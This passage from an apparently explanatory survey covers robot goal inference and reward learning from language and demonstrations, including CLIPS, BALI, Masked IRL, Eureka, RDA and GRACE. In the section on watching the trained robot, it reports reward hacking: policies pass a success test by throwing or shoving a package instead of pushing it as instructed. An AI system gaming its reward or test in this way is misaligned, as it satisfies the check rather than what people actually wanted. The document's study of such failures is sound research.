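CLIPS gave the true goal a higher probability than the other methods, and chose better help than the average participant. A perfect score for the goal was impossible because in some problems the goal was still ambiguous after all the evidence. CLIPS's goal probabilities correlated at 0.93 with the participants' average judgements, compared with 0.74 for inference from words alone, 0.15 for inference from actions alone and 0.10 for GPT-4V. For the choice of help, CLIPS's correlation was 0.96.

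The actions-only version did little better than a guess among four gems, partly because many of the chosen problems stopped before the person's movements had revealed much. In another test, where the assistants kept updating as the person continued, the actions-only version's precision in the puzzle rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. Much of the benefit of the instruction was that the robot could start helping earlier.

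In one puzzle problem, the human had taken a poor route to her goal, so CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and confidently gave the wrong help. When CLIPS kept watching and updating its inference, it chose the right help in every puzzle problem.

*Research Statement* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes CLIPS as 2.5 times as accurate as GPT-4V at inferring goals, but the two systems received different inputs. CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of the puzzle, while GPT-4V received an image and sometimes invented labels or misjudged which doors blocked which gems. When a player asked for "the red key", for example, GPT-4V inferred that she wanted the red gem and that the robot should fetch Key 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description. They also used a 2023 preview of GPT-4V, so its scores are weak evidence of how newer models would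 perform.

### What CLIPS needs in advance

An engineer has to list the possible goals before CLIPS can interpret anything. There were 4 in the puzzle and between 6 and 12 in each VirtualHome scenario, all equally likely at first. The engineer also has to describe the environment in a formal planning language, including every object and the effects of each action. CLIPS assumes that it can observe the whole state. The researchers also specified by hand which actions people tend to mention, and they adapted the planning method to each domain.

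If the true goal is missing from the list, CLIPS can never infer it. The table-setting goals, for instance, stop at four places. Suppose someone setting a table for five has put down four plates so far and asks for the forks and knives. The best match on the list is a table for four, so the robot would bring four of each. More evidence would not help, because the update only multiplies the weights of goals already on the list.

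CLIPS may also give no warning that something is wrong. Its weights always add up to one, so a probability of 0.98 means only that one goal explains the evidence much better than the others on the list. When she brings a fifth plate, CLIPS can explain this by lowering β, which amounts to assuming she is careless. CLIPS does not include a candidate for "some other goal", under which all actions are equally likely, but an engineer could add one.

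A longer list makes an omission less likely but takes more computation. CLIPS considers every goal and every command, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge becomes impractical when there are many.

Choosing from such a list is also a narrower problem than recovering a reward function. A goal in CLIPS is a set of end states, such as those in which the human holds the blue gem. In the puzzle, CLIPS also allows for four possible sets of action costs, since the human may prefer to leave more of the work to the robot. But for the robot arm that carries coffee, L (keep away from the laptop) and H (stay near the human) both end with the cup delivered and differ only in the route. CLIPS could distinguish them only if the possible action costs already depended on the distances to the laptop and to the human.

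The list also removes most of the ambiguity in demonstrations. In the earlier hall and kitchen example, a reward that favoured the doorway led to the same behaviour as the true reward. CLIPS would not have to choose between them if its only candidate were "reach the kitchen". Its success at inferring goals therefore does not show that actions and instructions can identify a reward in general.

### Letting the learner propose goals

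A system can generate candidate goals while observing someone's actions, instead of starting with a complete list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does this for a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The method uses common letter sequences to complete partial words, then uses inverse planning to discard words that the player's moves make implausible. If she puts "i" on top of "nk", the method might propose "pink". If she then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because she would have to move the "t" again.

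The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the problem. The method was about as accurate as one that considered every word, but needed far less computation. It still relied on a dictionary and used no instructions.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) introduced GOOD, a method that infers a person's goals from dialogue without using the person's actions. It keeps a changing set of these goals, written in ordinary language.

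*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words. If someone says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, a language model proposes dishes that fit both, scores them, and adds or removes dishes as the cooking continues. BALI then plans a few steps ahead and favours actions that suit the plausible dishes. It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting.

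The researchers tested BALI on 967 simulated cooking sessions, with and without a list of the 30 possible recipes. They counted each unnecessary step by the robot as a mistake, and measured accuracy as the share of steps at which its top guess was the right recipe.

| System | Mistakes, no list | Accuracy, no list | Mistakes, with list | Accuracy, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 6.20 | 53.5% |
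| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 4.98 | 49.1% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 2.12 | – |
| BALI, no questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 1.92 | 62.5% |
| BALI, with questions (small model) | 4.10 | 75.2% | 1.64 | 64.0% |

Without a list or questions, BALI's top guess was right only slightly more often than GOOD's, but BALI made about a third as many mistakes. Part of the reason may be that BALI looks for steps that suit several dishes, much as CLIPS chose the door that led to two gems. GOOD acted only on its most likely goal and did not plan ahead, so the comparison does not isolate the value of observing actions.

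The list still cut BALI's mistakes from 4.90 to 1.92 when BALI asked no questions. With the list, the actions-only system did almost as well, though it used a different algorithm in that case. Even when the systems didn't have the list, the simulated cook always made one of the same 30 recipes, never made an error and never changed her mind. Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot, but only in three sessions with members of their research group.

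BALI does not need a fixed list because it uses a language model to score how well goals and actions fit together. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can vary and are hard to interpret. CLIPS's probabilities are easier to trace because each comes from an explicit plan and the wording of a command.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model where CLIPS uses a planner. A person and a robot build something together, but each sees the target from a different viewpoint. For every candidate target, the language model predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what she has done. As in CLIPS, someone has to supply the candidate targets.

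## Masked inverse reinforcement learning: using words to mark what matters

A robot that has inferred the right goal may still not know how the person wants it to get there. In the coffee example, it may not know whether to keep away from the laptop (L) or stay near the human (H). An instruction could help by specifying which parts of the scene the reward should depend on. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea, called masked inverse reinforcement learning, and tested it on a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a human.

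### How a reward model learns the wrong feature

Suppose a learner describes each route by two numbers, one for how far it keeps from the laptop and one for how close it passes to the human. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The demonstrated route has a 1 for both, and the alternative has a 0 for both. Under the noisily rational model, the probability of the demonstrations then depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the demonstrations can't determine each weight separately. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them by the same amount, so the learned reward gives both features equal weight.

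The table compares this reward with two others that have the same sum. For the last column, someone has moved the laptop beside the human, so the arm must either stay far from both or pass close to both.

| Weight on distance from the laptop | Weight on closeness to the human | Probability of the shown route | Probability of the wide route after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
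| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If the person wants L, only the first reward still works after the move. The other two rely on a spurious correlation that can't be detected in the original room. A real reward model has far more than two inputs, and with only a handful of demonstrations, some inputs will match the person's choices by accident.

Minjune Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. (The first author of Masked IRL is a different Hwang, Minyoung.) They trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of trajectories rather than on demonstrations. In one task, a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was red in every training comparison. The reward model ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still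 red, but only 54.0% after the researchers swapped the colours. A model that used camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, so it was mostly judging by colour.

Reward models for chatbots have a similar weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives length and style as examples of features that can affect a response's score without making the response better.

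### Completing a vague command

Masked IRL starts with the command, because people often leave part of it out. Hwang and colleagues study two kinds of omission. "Stay away" omits the object, so the demonstration has to show what the arm should avoid. "Table" omits the relation, so the demonstration has to show whether the person wants the arm close to the table or far from it.

GPT-5, a language model, receives the command, a description of the scene and two trajectories written as numbers. One is the demonstration, and the other is the shortest path between its start and end points, which represents what the arm would do if the person had no preferences. GPT-5 then completes the command so that it explains the difference between the two trajectories. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar comparison.

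Here is an example with invented distances:

| Measurement | Shortest path | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance from the laptop | 10 cm | 35 cm |
| Horizontal distance from the human | 70 cm | 45 cm |
| Height above the table | 25 cm | 10 cm |

If the person said "Stay away", she probably meant the laptop, since that is the only thing the arm moved away from. If she said "Table", she probably meant "Stay close to the table". But "Stay close" would still be ambiguous, because the arm moved closer to both the human and the table.

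The prompt includes some physical guidance, such as using height for the table and horizontal distance for the laptop, along with instructions to keep the original wording, mention each object only once and return one or two commands. If GPT-5 returns two, the training data pairs each with the demonstration. This gives the reward model more examples, but if the person meant only one of the commands, the other is a false example. A Bayesian learner could instead divide its belief between the two.

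The method also uses the same demonstration twice, first to complete the command and then to fit the reward. Suppose the person wants the arm to stay away from the table, but she also happens to keep it away from the laptop in this demonstration. If GPT-5 takes the command to be about the laptop, the reward model will then learn a preference about the laptop from the same route that misled GPT-5.

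### Marking 19 numbers

At each moment, 19 numbers describe the scene. Three give the position of the robot's gripper, nine its orientation, three the position of the human, three the position of the laptop, and one the height of the table. A second language model, GPT-4o, reads the completed command and gives each number a 1 if it matters and a 0 if not. This list is the relevance mask. For "Stay away from the laptop", a good mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and zeros for the other 13 numbers.

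In an earlier workshop version, the researchers trace the idea to *Contextual Reliability* (2023), which proposed having experts annotate a small part of the training data with the features that matter in each context. In Masked IRL, a language model writes these annotations from the person's command.

The training objective has two parts:

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ)

L_mask(θ) = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

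The first part, L_IRL, is small when the demonstrations are likely under the noisily rational model, as in LC-RL. The second part is the masking loss. For every state s in a demonstration and every dimension j with a mark mⱼ of 0, the program adds a random number between 0 and 1 to that dimension to get the altered state s⁽ʲ⁾, then measures how much this changes the reward r for the command ℓ. λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes these changes. When mⱼ is 1, the factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero, so the reward can depend on that dimension without a penalty.

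The masking loss is easiest to understand for a linear reward, which multiplies each dimension sⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds the results. If ε is the random number, then

|r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)| = |wⱼ(sⱼ + ε) − wⱼsⱼ| = |wⱼ| ε

The average of ε is ½, so the expected penalty is ½|wⱼ| for every state. With several unmarked dimensions, it is half the sum of their absolute weights. This is a lasso penalty, which tends to push unneeded weights to exactly zero. Masked IRL applies it only to the dimensions that the command leaves unmarked.

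This breaks the tie in the example with two weights. The command "Stay away from the laptop" leaves closeness to the human unmarked. With λ = 0.2 and each route counted as a single state, the penalty is 0 for the weights (2, 0), 0.1 for (1, 1) and 0.2 for (0, 2). All three explain the demonstrations equally well, so the learner now selects (2, 0), which has the lowest penalty.

The workshop version, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu), writes the penalty as a squared difference. For a linear reward, the penalty is then proportional to the square of the weight, so it puts very little pressure on weights that are already small.

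The actual reward model is a neural network. For each of the 19 numbers, it computes two values from the command, multiplies the number by one and adds the other, then passes the results through further layers. In principle, the network could use this first step to ignore the human whenever the command is about the laptop. But L_IRL doesn't push it to do so as long as closeness to the human helps explain the demonstrations, and the masking loss does. After training, the network needs only the command and the state, not the mask.

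### Why a penalty is safer than deletion

A simpler method, which Hwang and colleagues call explicit masking, sets every unmarked number to zero before the input reaches the network. It works well if the marks are right, but if GPT-4o fails to mark a number that matters, the network cannot recover it.

Suppose the person cares about the laptop, but the mask leaves it out by mistake. In her demonstrations, she takes the route that avoids the laptop 88% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 2 on distance from the laptop. If that distance is deleted from the learner's input, its weight is effectively zero, and the learner rates both routes equally. With the masking loss instead, averaged over the demonstrations and with λ = 0.2, the best weight is the one at which the model predicts that she takes the avoiding route 88 − 10 = 78% of the time. This weight is 1.27, so the learner underestimates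 how much she cares but still avoids the laptop.

The advantage disappears if λ is too large. In this example, the weight falls to zero once λ reaches about 0.76, and the penalty then does as much harm as deletion. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot, but those values are not comparable with the ones here because their trajectories have 21 states and their reward is not linear. The right λ also depends on the units. For a linear reward, measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres makes its weight, and therefore its penalty, a hundred times smaller.

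### Tests with complete commands

In the simulated tests, each person could have preferences about five features, which were four distances (from the table, the human, the laptop and the human's face) and the orientation of the mug. For each feature, she could want more of it, want less of it or not care. Excluding the case in which she cares about none of them, that makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations. Fifty of these involve one or two features, 80 three, and 112 four or five.

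The researchers placed the objects in 20 arrangements, chose ten pairs of start and end points in each, and produced five trajectories per pair by randomly bending the shortest path. They trained the reward models on 40 preferences, then fine-tuned them briefly on demonstrations of 30 new preferences. The simulated results therefore show how well a model adapts to a new preference from a few demonstrations, rather than how it responds to a new command without any.

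Each model was tested on pairs of new trajectories among objects in new positions. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the learned reward is higher for the truly better trajectory, so guessing would give 50%. The version of LC-RL in this comparison is the same network trained without the masking loss.

Masked IRL matched or beat LC-RL whether the preferences involved few features or many, with win rates up to 15% higher. To perform comparably, LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL, and deletion needed up to a third more. The workshop version included a test with a separate network for each preference, in which masking helped most when only one feature mattered and less as the number rose to five. This makes sense, since there is less to mask when more features matter.

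The researchers also compared GPT-4o's marks with perfect ones derived from the true preferences. With perfect marks, deletion and the masking loss both beat LC-RL. With GPT-4o's marks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations increased, while the masking loss gave steady gains over LC-RL. Hwang and colleagues think that deletion removed numbers the network needed. This would explain why deletion fell further behind with more data, since more demonstrations can outweigh a penalty but cannot restore a deleted number.

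### Tests with vague commands

For the vague commands, the researchers used only six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the human. A program removed either the object or the relation from each command, and they paired each version with ten demonstrations.

GPT-5 completed 76.4% of the commands correctly. Guessing would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the relation was missing, or about 42% overall. A reply counted as correct if any of the returned commands matched the intended one, but this can't have raised the score much, because GPT-5 returned only 1.12 commands on average. The 76.4% combines both kinds of omission, so it doesn't show which was harder to repair.

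The researchers then checked GPT-4o's marks against the correct ones. The table gives the marks' precision and recall, and F1, which combines the two.

| Command given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

When GPT-4o received a vague command, almost half the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Completing the command removed many of these. But recall fell slightly, from 0.910 to 0.882, although the original table's caption says every measure improved. One possible reason is that a wrong completion directs GPT-4o to the wrong object, whereas a vague command may lead it to mark several objects, including the right one.

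With clear commands, GPT-4o never missed a number that mattered for the six single-feature preferences, the only ones the table covers. It may well have missed something in commands that combined up to five features, including the mug's orientation, which requires picking the right entries of a rotation matrix. Such misses could still explain why deletion failed in the first experiment, even though the commands there were also clear.

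On new preferences, completed commands improved the win rates of all three methods. Masked IRL with completed commands did best, with a win rate 21.4% higher than that of LC-RL with vague commands. That comparison changes both the loss and the commands. LC-RL also could not have done well, because it received "Stay away" for three different preferences and had to score a trajectory the same way whether the person meant the table, the laptop or the human. Masked IRL received a command that GPT-5 had already completed using a demonstration.

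GPT-5 completed the commands in five rounds, and the researchers used only the most accurate round for training. The F1 scores varied little between rounds, with a standard error of 0.009, so this choice probably did not improve the results by much. Still, the researchers needed the right answers to pick the most accurate round, and someone teaching a robot at home would not have them.

Real commands can also be vague in less regular ways than those a program generates. The researchers used only one feature because omitting several objects at once produces unnatural sentences such as "Stay away from this and stay away from that". People might instead say "Careful!" or "Not so close, and keep it level". The experiment doesn't show how well GPT-5 would complete commands like these.

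### Tests on a real arm

Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. Two experts guided the arm by hand, demonstrating each preference twice in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. Here the researchers did test the reward models on new preferences without further training.

They measured regret, the true reward the robot loses by choosing the trajectory its learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one available. Masked IRL's average regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's with GPT-4o's marks and 59.4% lower with perfect marks. Better marks would reduce regret further, but GPT-4o's marks already provided most of the benefit.

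The robot chose from a fixed set of fairly ordinary test trajectories. A planner that generates its own trajectories might find one whose predicted reward is far too high, so regret could be higher in normal use.

The researchers also added noise to the irrelevant dimensions and measured how much the reward varied. It varied less for Masked IRL than for the other methods. This confirms that the masking loss worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the reward is good, because the reward also wouldn't vary if a model gave every state the same score.

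MIT AeroAstro's article *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* goes further than the Masked IRL paper. It describes an arm that had trained on 50 demonstrations and learned to avoid a computer by elaborating on the command "stay away". In the paper, 50 is the number of preferences, and the results on the real arm come from the methods tested with complete commands. The evidence that Masked IRL can handle vague commands comes from simulation.

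### Correlations that marks cannot remove

A mask can stop the reward from depending on the human's coordinates, but not on the place where the human usually stands. Suppose the human is in the same corner in every demonstration. The network can learn to favour that corner from the gripper's position alone, which a command about the laptop marks as relevant. The masking loss would not penalise this reward, and the arm would still go to the corner after the human has left. Training with many arrangements of the objects, as Hwang and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

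Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, studied a similar problem without language. Their simulated robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the corrections only moved the arm away, all the models they tried avoided the area around both objects rather than just the laptop. When the researchers instead kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one model learned something close to the true preference, while two others avoided too wide an area. The study was small, and the researchers produced the corrections themselves, but the result agrees with the theory that changing the environment can separate rewards that look identical in one environment.

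A person can also remove a correlation by giving a reason. In the experiment with the cubes, Minjune Hwang and colleagues attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison. Their method, ReCouPLe, treats the reason as a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories, and splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to predict the preference and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. As in Masked IRL, the words determine what the reward may depend on, and a penalty discourages the reward from depending on anything else.

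ReCouPLe trained on two tasks at once. In the second task, the larger cube was blue, which already weakened the link between colour and reward. After the colour swap, training on both tasks without reasons gave 60.0% accuracy on the first task, and adding reasons raised it to 82.0%. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy was 78.3%. A program wrote the reasons, so they were always correct. The researchers acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy.

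### Silence and missing features

Masked IRL treats whatever the command leaves out as irrelevant. This was safe in the tests with complete commands, because each command covered every feature the simulated person cared about. Human teachers are less thorough, as Sumers and colleagues found in their collecting game. If someone says "Stay away from the laptop" and assumes the arm will not bump into her, the mask marks her position with zeros, and the masking loss penalises the reward for depending on her position.

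According to MIT AeroAstro, Minyoung Hwang says the method can help with crucial things a person does not mention, such as a laptop in the way of a robot fetching a snack. The tests with vague commands cover a narrower case, where the command is incomplete but refers to the person's only preference. GPT-5 is also instructed to keep the original wording, so it can fill in a missing object but has little room to add a second preference evident in the demonstration.

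The mask also doesn't specify the direction of a preference. "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" should produce the same mask, so the network has to learn the difference from the demonstrations and the wording of the command. The mask can select only from the numbers the engineers provided. None of the 19 numbers gives the position of a phone on the table, for example, so the mask can't mark that position as relevant even if the person cares about it.

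The same MIT laboratory later addressed this last problem in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). Its method, FLEX, uses a language model to edit a list of features after each correction from the user. It can remove a feature, add a new one or broaden an existing one, for example from the laptop to all electronic devices. In simulated navigation tasks scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a method that could only remove features scored 1.00 on tasks that required only removal, 0.70 on those that required broadening a feature, and 0.43 on those that required both adding and removing one. FLEX scored at least 0.91 on all seven kinds of task.

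In a study, 12 people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than the method that only removed features. But the researchers assigned the preferences and chose ones that most people would recognise, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They report that FLEX breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive, because it relies on the language model's common sense. A person who wants her coffee right beside the laptop might have to correct such a robot many times. FLEX also uses language only to decide which features matter. If the person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further" and has to learn the right distance from demonstrations.

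## Language models that write reward code

FLEX and Masked IRL use a language model to decide which features matter, and a separate learner infers the reward. A language model can also write the whole reward function as a program. This code runs quickly in a simulator, and a person can read it.

A program needs exact numbers, and instructions seldom contain any. Suppose someone tells the coffee robot, "Be quick, but keep away from the laptop." A language model might write this program, which runs once a second:

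```
def reward(distance_to_laptop):
    time_cost = 1.0
    near_cost = w if distance_to_laptop < 0.30 else 0.0
    return -time_cost - near_cost
```

The instruction names both terms, but it does not specify the value of w or that "away" means 30 centimetres. Suppose the robot can take a direct route (6 seconds, 3 of them near the laptop), a middle route (8 seconds, 1 near the laptop) or a wide route (11 seconds, none near it).

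| w | Direct route | Middle route | Wide route | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.5 | −8.5 | −11 | Direct |
| 2 | −12 | −10 | −11 | Middle |
| 5 | −21 | −13 | −11 | Wide |

The direct route is best if w is below 1, the middle route if w is between 1 and 3, and the wide route if w is above 3. All these programs fit the instruction, so choosing w requires other information.

### Writing rewards from text

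Three systems from 2023 established this approach. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe how each one worked. Language to Rewards translated descriptions of robot motions into reward code, and a controller then found actions that scored well. Text2Reward wrote a program from the user's request and the environment's source code, then revised it as the user gave feedback. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, replaced the user's feedback with an automatic loop:

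1. A language model reads the environment's source code and a task description, and writes a batch of reward programs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program.
3. Eureka picks the program whose policy scores highest on a measure of success that a person has supplied.
4. The language model receives this program, along with statistics on how each reward term changed during training, and writes a new batch.

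Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most of its tasks. But the third step requires somebody to define success beforehand, in addition to describing the task. Cardenoso and Caarls remove this requirement in LEARN-Opt, where language models derive the measure of success from written descriptions of the system and the task. They report results as good as Eureka's or better, though the average program failed and they needed several runs to find a good one. Because the same descriptions determine both the reward and the test of it, a misreading could affect both and go unnoticed.

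Later systems use different kinds of feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CARD, which uses recorded trajectories to revise the code without training a new policy each time, and another method that writes rewards from video demonstrations.

### Watching the trained robot

Eureka's statistics do not show how a robot reached its goal. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, used a vision-language model to examine the robot's behaviour as well. (Hojoon Lee, the first author, is not the Tony Lee who led the work on RoboReward.)

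The Reward Design Agent (RDA) gives GPT-5 an instruction, the environment's code and an image. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. GPT-5 then looks at frames from three attempts by each policy and at the logged value of every reward term. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the program with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses its explanations to revise the code and, if necessary, reword a subtask. The process runs for five rounds.

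The researchers tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and 4 tasks from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid uses its whole body. They ran Eureka with the same model, instructions and computing budget. "Success" is each benchmark's yes-or-no test. "Alignment" is GPT-4.1's rating of how well videos of the robot follow the instruction, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

| Reward | Alignment, ManiSkill | Success, ManiSkill | Alignment, HumanoidBench | Success, HumanoidBench |
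|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded about as often as RDA's but followed the instructions less well. In one task, for example, the instruction is to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The success test checks only whether the package is within 10 centimetres of the target horizontally, and one of Eureka's policies passed by throwing the package there. Because the test doesn't distinguish throwing from pushing, a high success rate did not indicate to Eureka that the reward needed to change.

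With RDA's first policies for this task, the robot also took a shortcut by leaning its torso on the package and driving it to the target. RDA soon reached a success rate of 1.0, but its alignment was only 0.30. GPT-5 detected that the robot was not using both hands and revised the program to make the reward for forward movement proportional to the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand scores 0, the average is 0.4, but the lower score is 0, so pushing with one hand earns no reward. Alignment eventually rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

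Looking at the behaviour also helped with PlugCharger, a ManiSkill task that only RDA solved. In one early attempt, the robot picked up the charger, lined it up with the socket and hovered there. One early program had a term worth up to 2 points that shrank gradually with distance, so pushing the charger through the last centimetre added only 0.36. A revised program included another term that rose steeply near the socket and added up to 1.26 over the same centimetre.

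An ablation on these two tasks suggests that the visual feedback was the main improvement. Eureka's average alignment was 0.31. Starting each round from the best policy so far raised it to 0.35, and adding the visual analysis raised it to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks then made little difference to alignment but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0.

The alignment scores need some caution because GPT-4.1 rated the videos and no people did. RDA also selects its programs using GPT-5's judgement of similar images, so it partly optimises for the kind of rating that GPT-4.1 gives. Lee and colleagues say they divide a rating from 1 to 5 by five. The lowest possible score would then be 0.2, but they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task, so they must have rescaled the ratings in some other way. The search also takes a lot of compute, at 240 to 360 GPU hours for a humanoid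 task.

GPT-5's revisions can also add requirements that are not in the user's instruction. The full instruction for the package task specifies firm contact with both hands, but GPT-5 changed the subtask to require both palms flat on the package, which may be a sensible reading.

### Programs from demonstrations alone

A language model can also infer a reward program without a description of success. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, gave a language model successful trajectories from an expert and other trajectories, mostly from an untrained agent, and asked for a program that scores the expert's states highly and the others low. They measure a program's fitness as

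f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

Here r(s) is the reward for state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes the recorded action a in that state. D is between 0 and 1 and rises with the reward, so fitness is highest when the program clearly separates the two groups.

GRACE improves this score with evolutionary search because a program cannot be adjusted gradually, as a neural network's weights can. It starts with a population of programs and picks some to revise, each with probability proportional to exp(fitness). The language model receives a program's source code, some states that the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a new version. GRACE keeps the fittest programs and repeats this process for up to 100 rounds. It can also train an agent on the best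 program and add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples. These trajectories may reveal ways to earn the reward without doing the task.

BabyAI is a set of grid puzzles in which an agent moves among coloured balls, keys and doors. Given eight expert trajectories for each of 20 puzzles, GRACE found programs that scored every expert state in the test data above every negative one. The table compares the success rates of agents trained on these programs, agents trained on the true reward, and agents trained with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that had 2,000 expert trajectories per puzzle.

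| Puzzle | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Put an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All puzzles with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

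Agents trained with GRACE's reward programs sometimes did better than agents trained with the true reward, which gives points only at the end, because the programs also reward progress. On the task with the door that matches the key, the agent trained with GRACE did much worse, even though the program perfectly separated the expert's recorded states from the untrained agent's. An agent in training visits many states that neither of them reached, and a program can be wrong about those.

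GRACE probably needs so few demonstrations because of what the language model already knows. A huge number of reward functions fit eight trajectories, but few of them are short programs about balls and doors that a programmer would be likely to write. GRACE also receives some language. The single program that covers all the puzzles takes the written goal, such as "the red ball", as an input, but nobody describes what counts as reaching it.

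Some of GRACE's rewards missed part of the intended task. For the two doors, they often ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For the sorting puzzle, they sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. As in Demo2Reward's can task, the successful demonstrations could not show that these details were required. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable failed trajectory easily corrects these errors. An explicit instruction could also have done so.

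The second set of tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move virtual bodies. Here the input is a list of numbers instead of a grid of named objects. The table shows average returns. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the programs for GRACE.

| Body | True reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 |
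| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 |

As an aid, the language model in GRACE wrote a function that calculated the mean, spread and other statistics of each number in the state for the expert and for the learner. This worked well for the simpler bodies, but GRACE fell behind GAIL on the humanoid, which has the longest state. The researchers think the language model has trouble reasoning about long arrays of numbers written as text. Each task also took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

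For Android phones, the researchers had 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks. GRACE's program reached perfect accuracy on held-out trajectories, but the test was fairly easy because the negative examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Settings, and included few near misses, such as a timer set to the wrong time. The researchers also trained agents on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulator for phone apps, but reported the results only as an averaged training curve.

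### Using words for the terms and demonstrations for the weights

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) divides the work between a vision-language model and IRL. GPT-4o receives a task description, the code that defines the robot's observations, and images of a demonstration. For walking tasks, one image shows the robot at several moments, and for handling objects, four frames show the stages of the task. GPT-4o then writes a program that calculates features, such as forward speed, but does not assign their weights.

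IRL then sets the weights θ for a reward that adds the features together. The update works like LC-RL's, but it compares features instead of visits to states:

change in θ ∝ (features in the demonstrations − features under the current policy)

ELEMENTAL sums each feature over a trajectory, then averages the totals across trajectories. It trains the current policy on the current reward. After each update, ELEMENTAL rescales the weights so that their absolute values add up to one.

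Suppose the person in the coffee example demonstrates the task ten times, taking the middle route seven times, the wide route twice and the direct route once. If both costs start at 1, a noisily rational agent would take the direct and middle routes with probability 0.468 each and the wide route with probability 0.063.

| Feature | Average in demonstrations | Average with equal costs | Change in the cost |
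|---|---|---|---|
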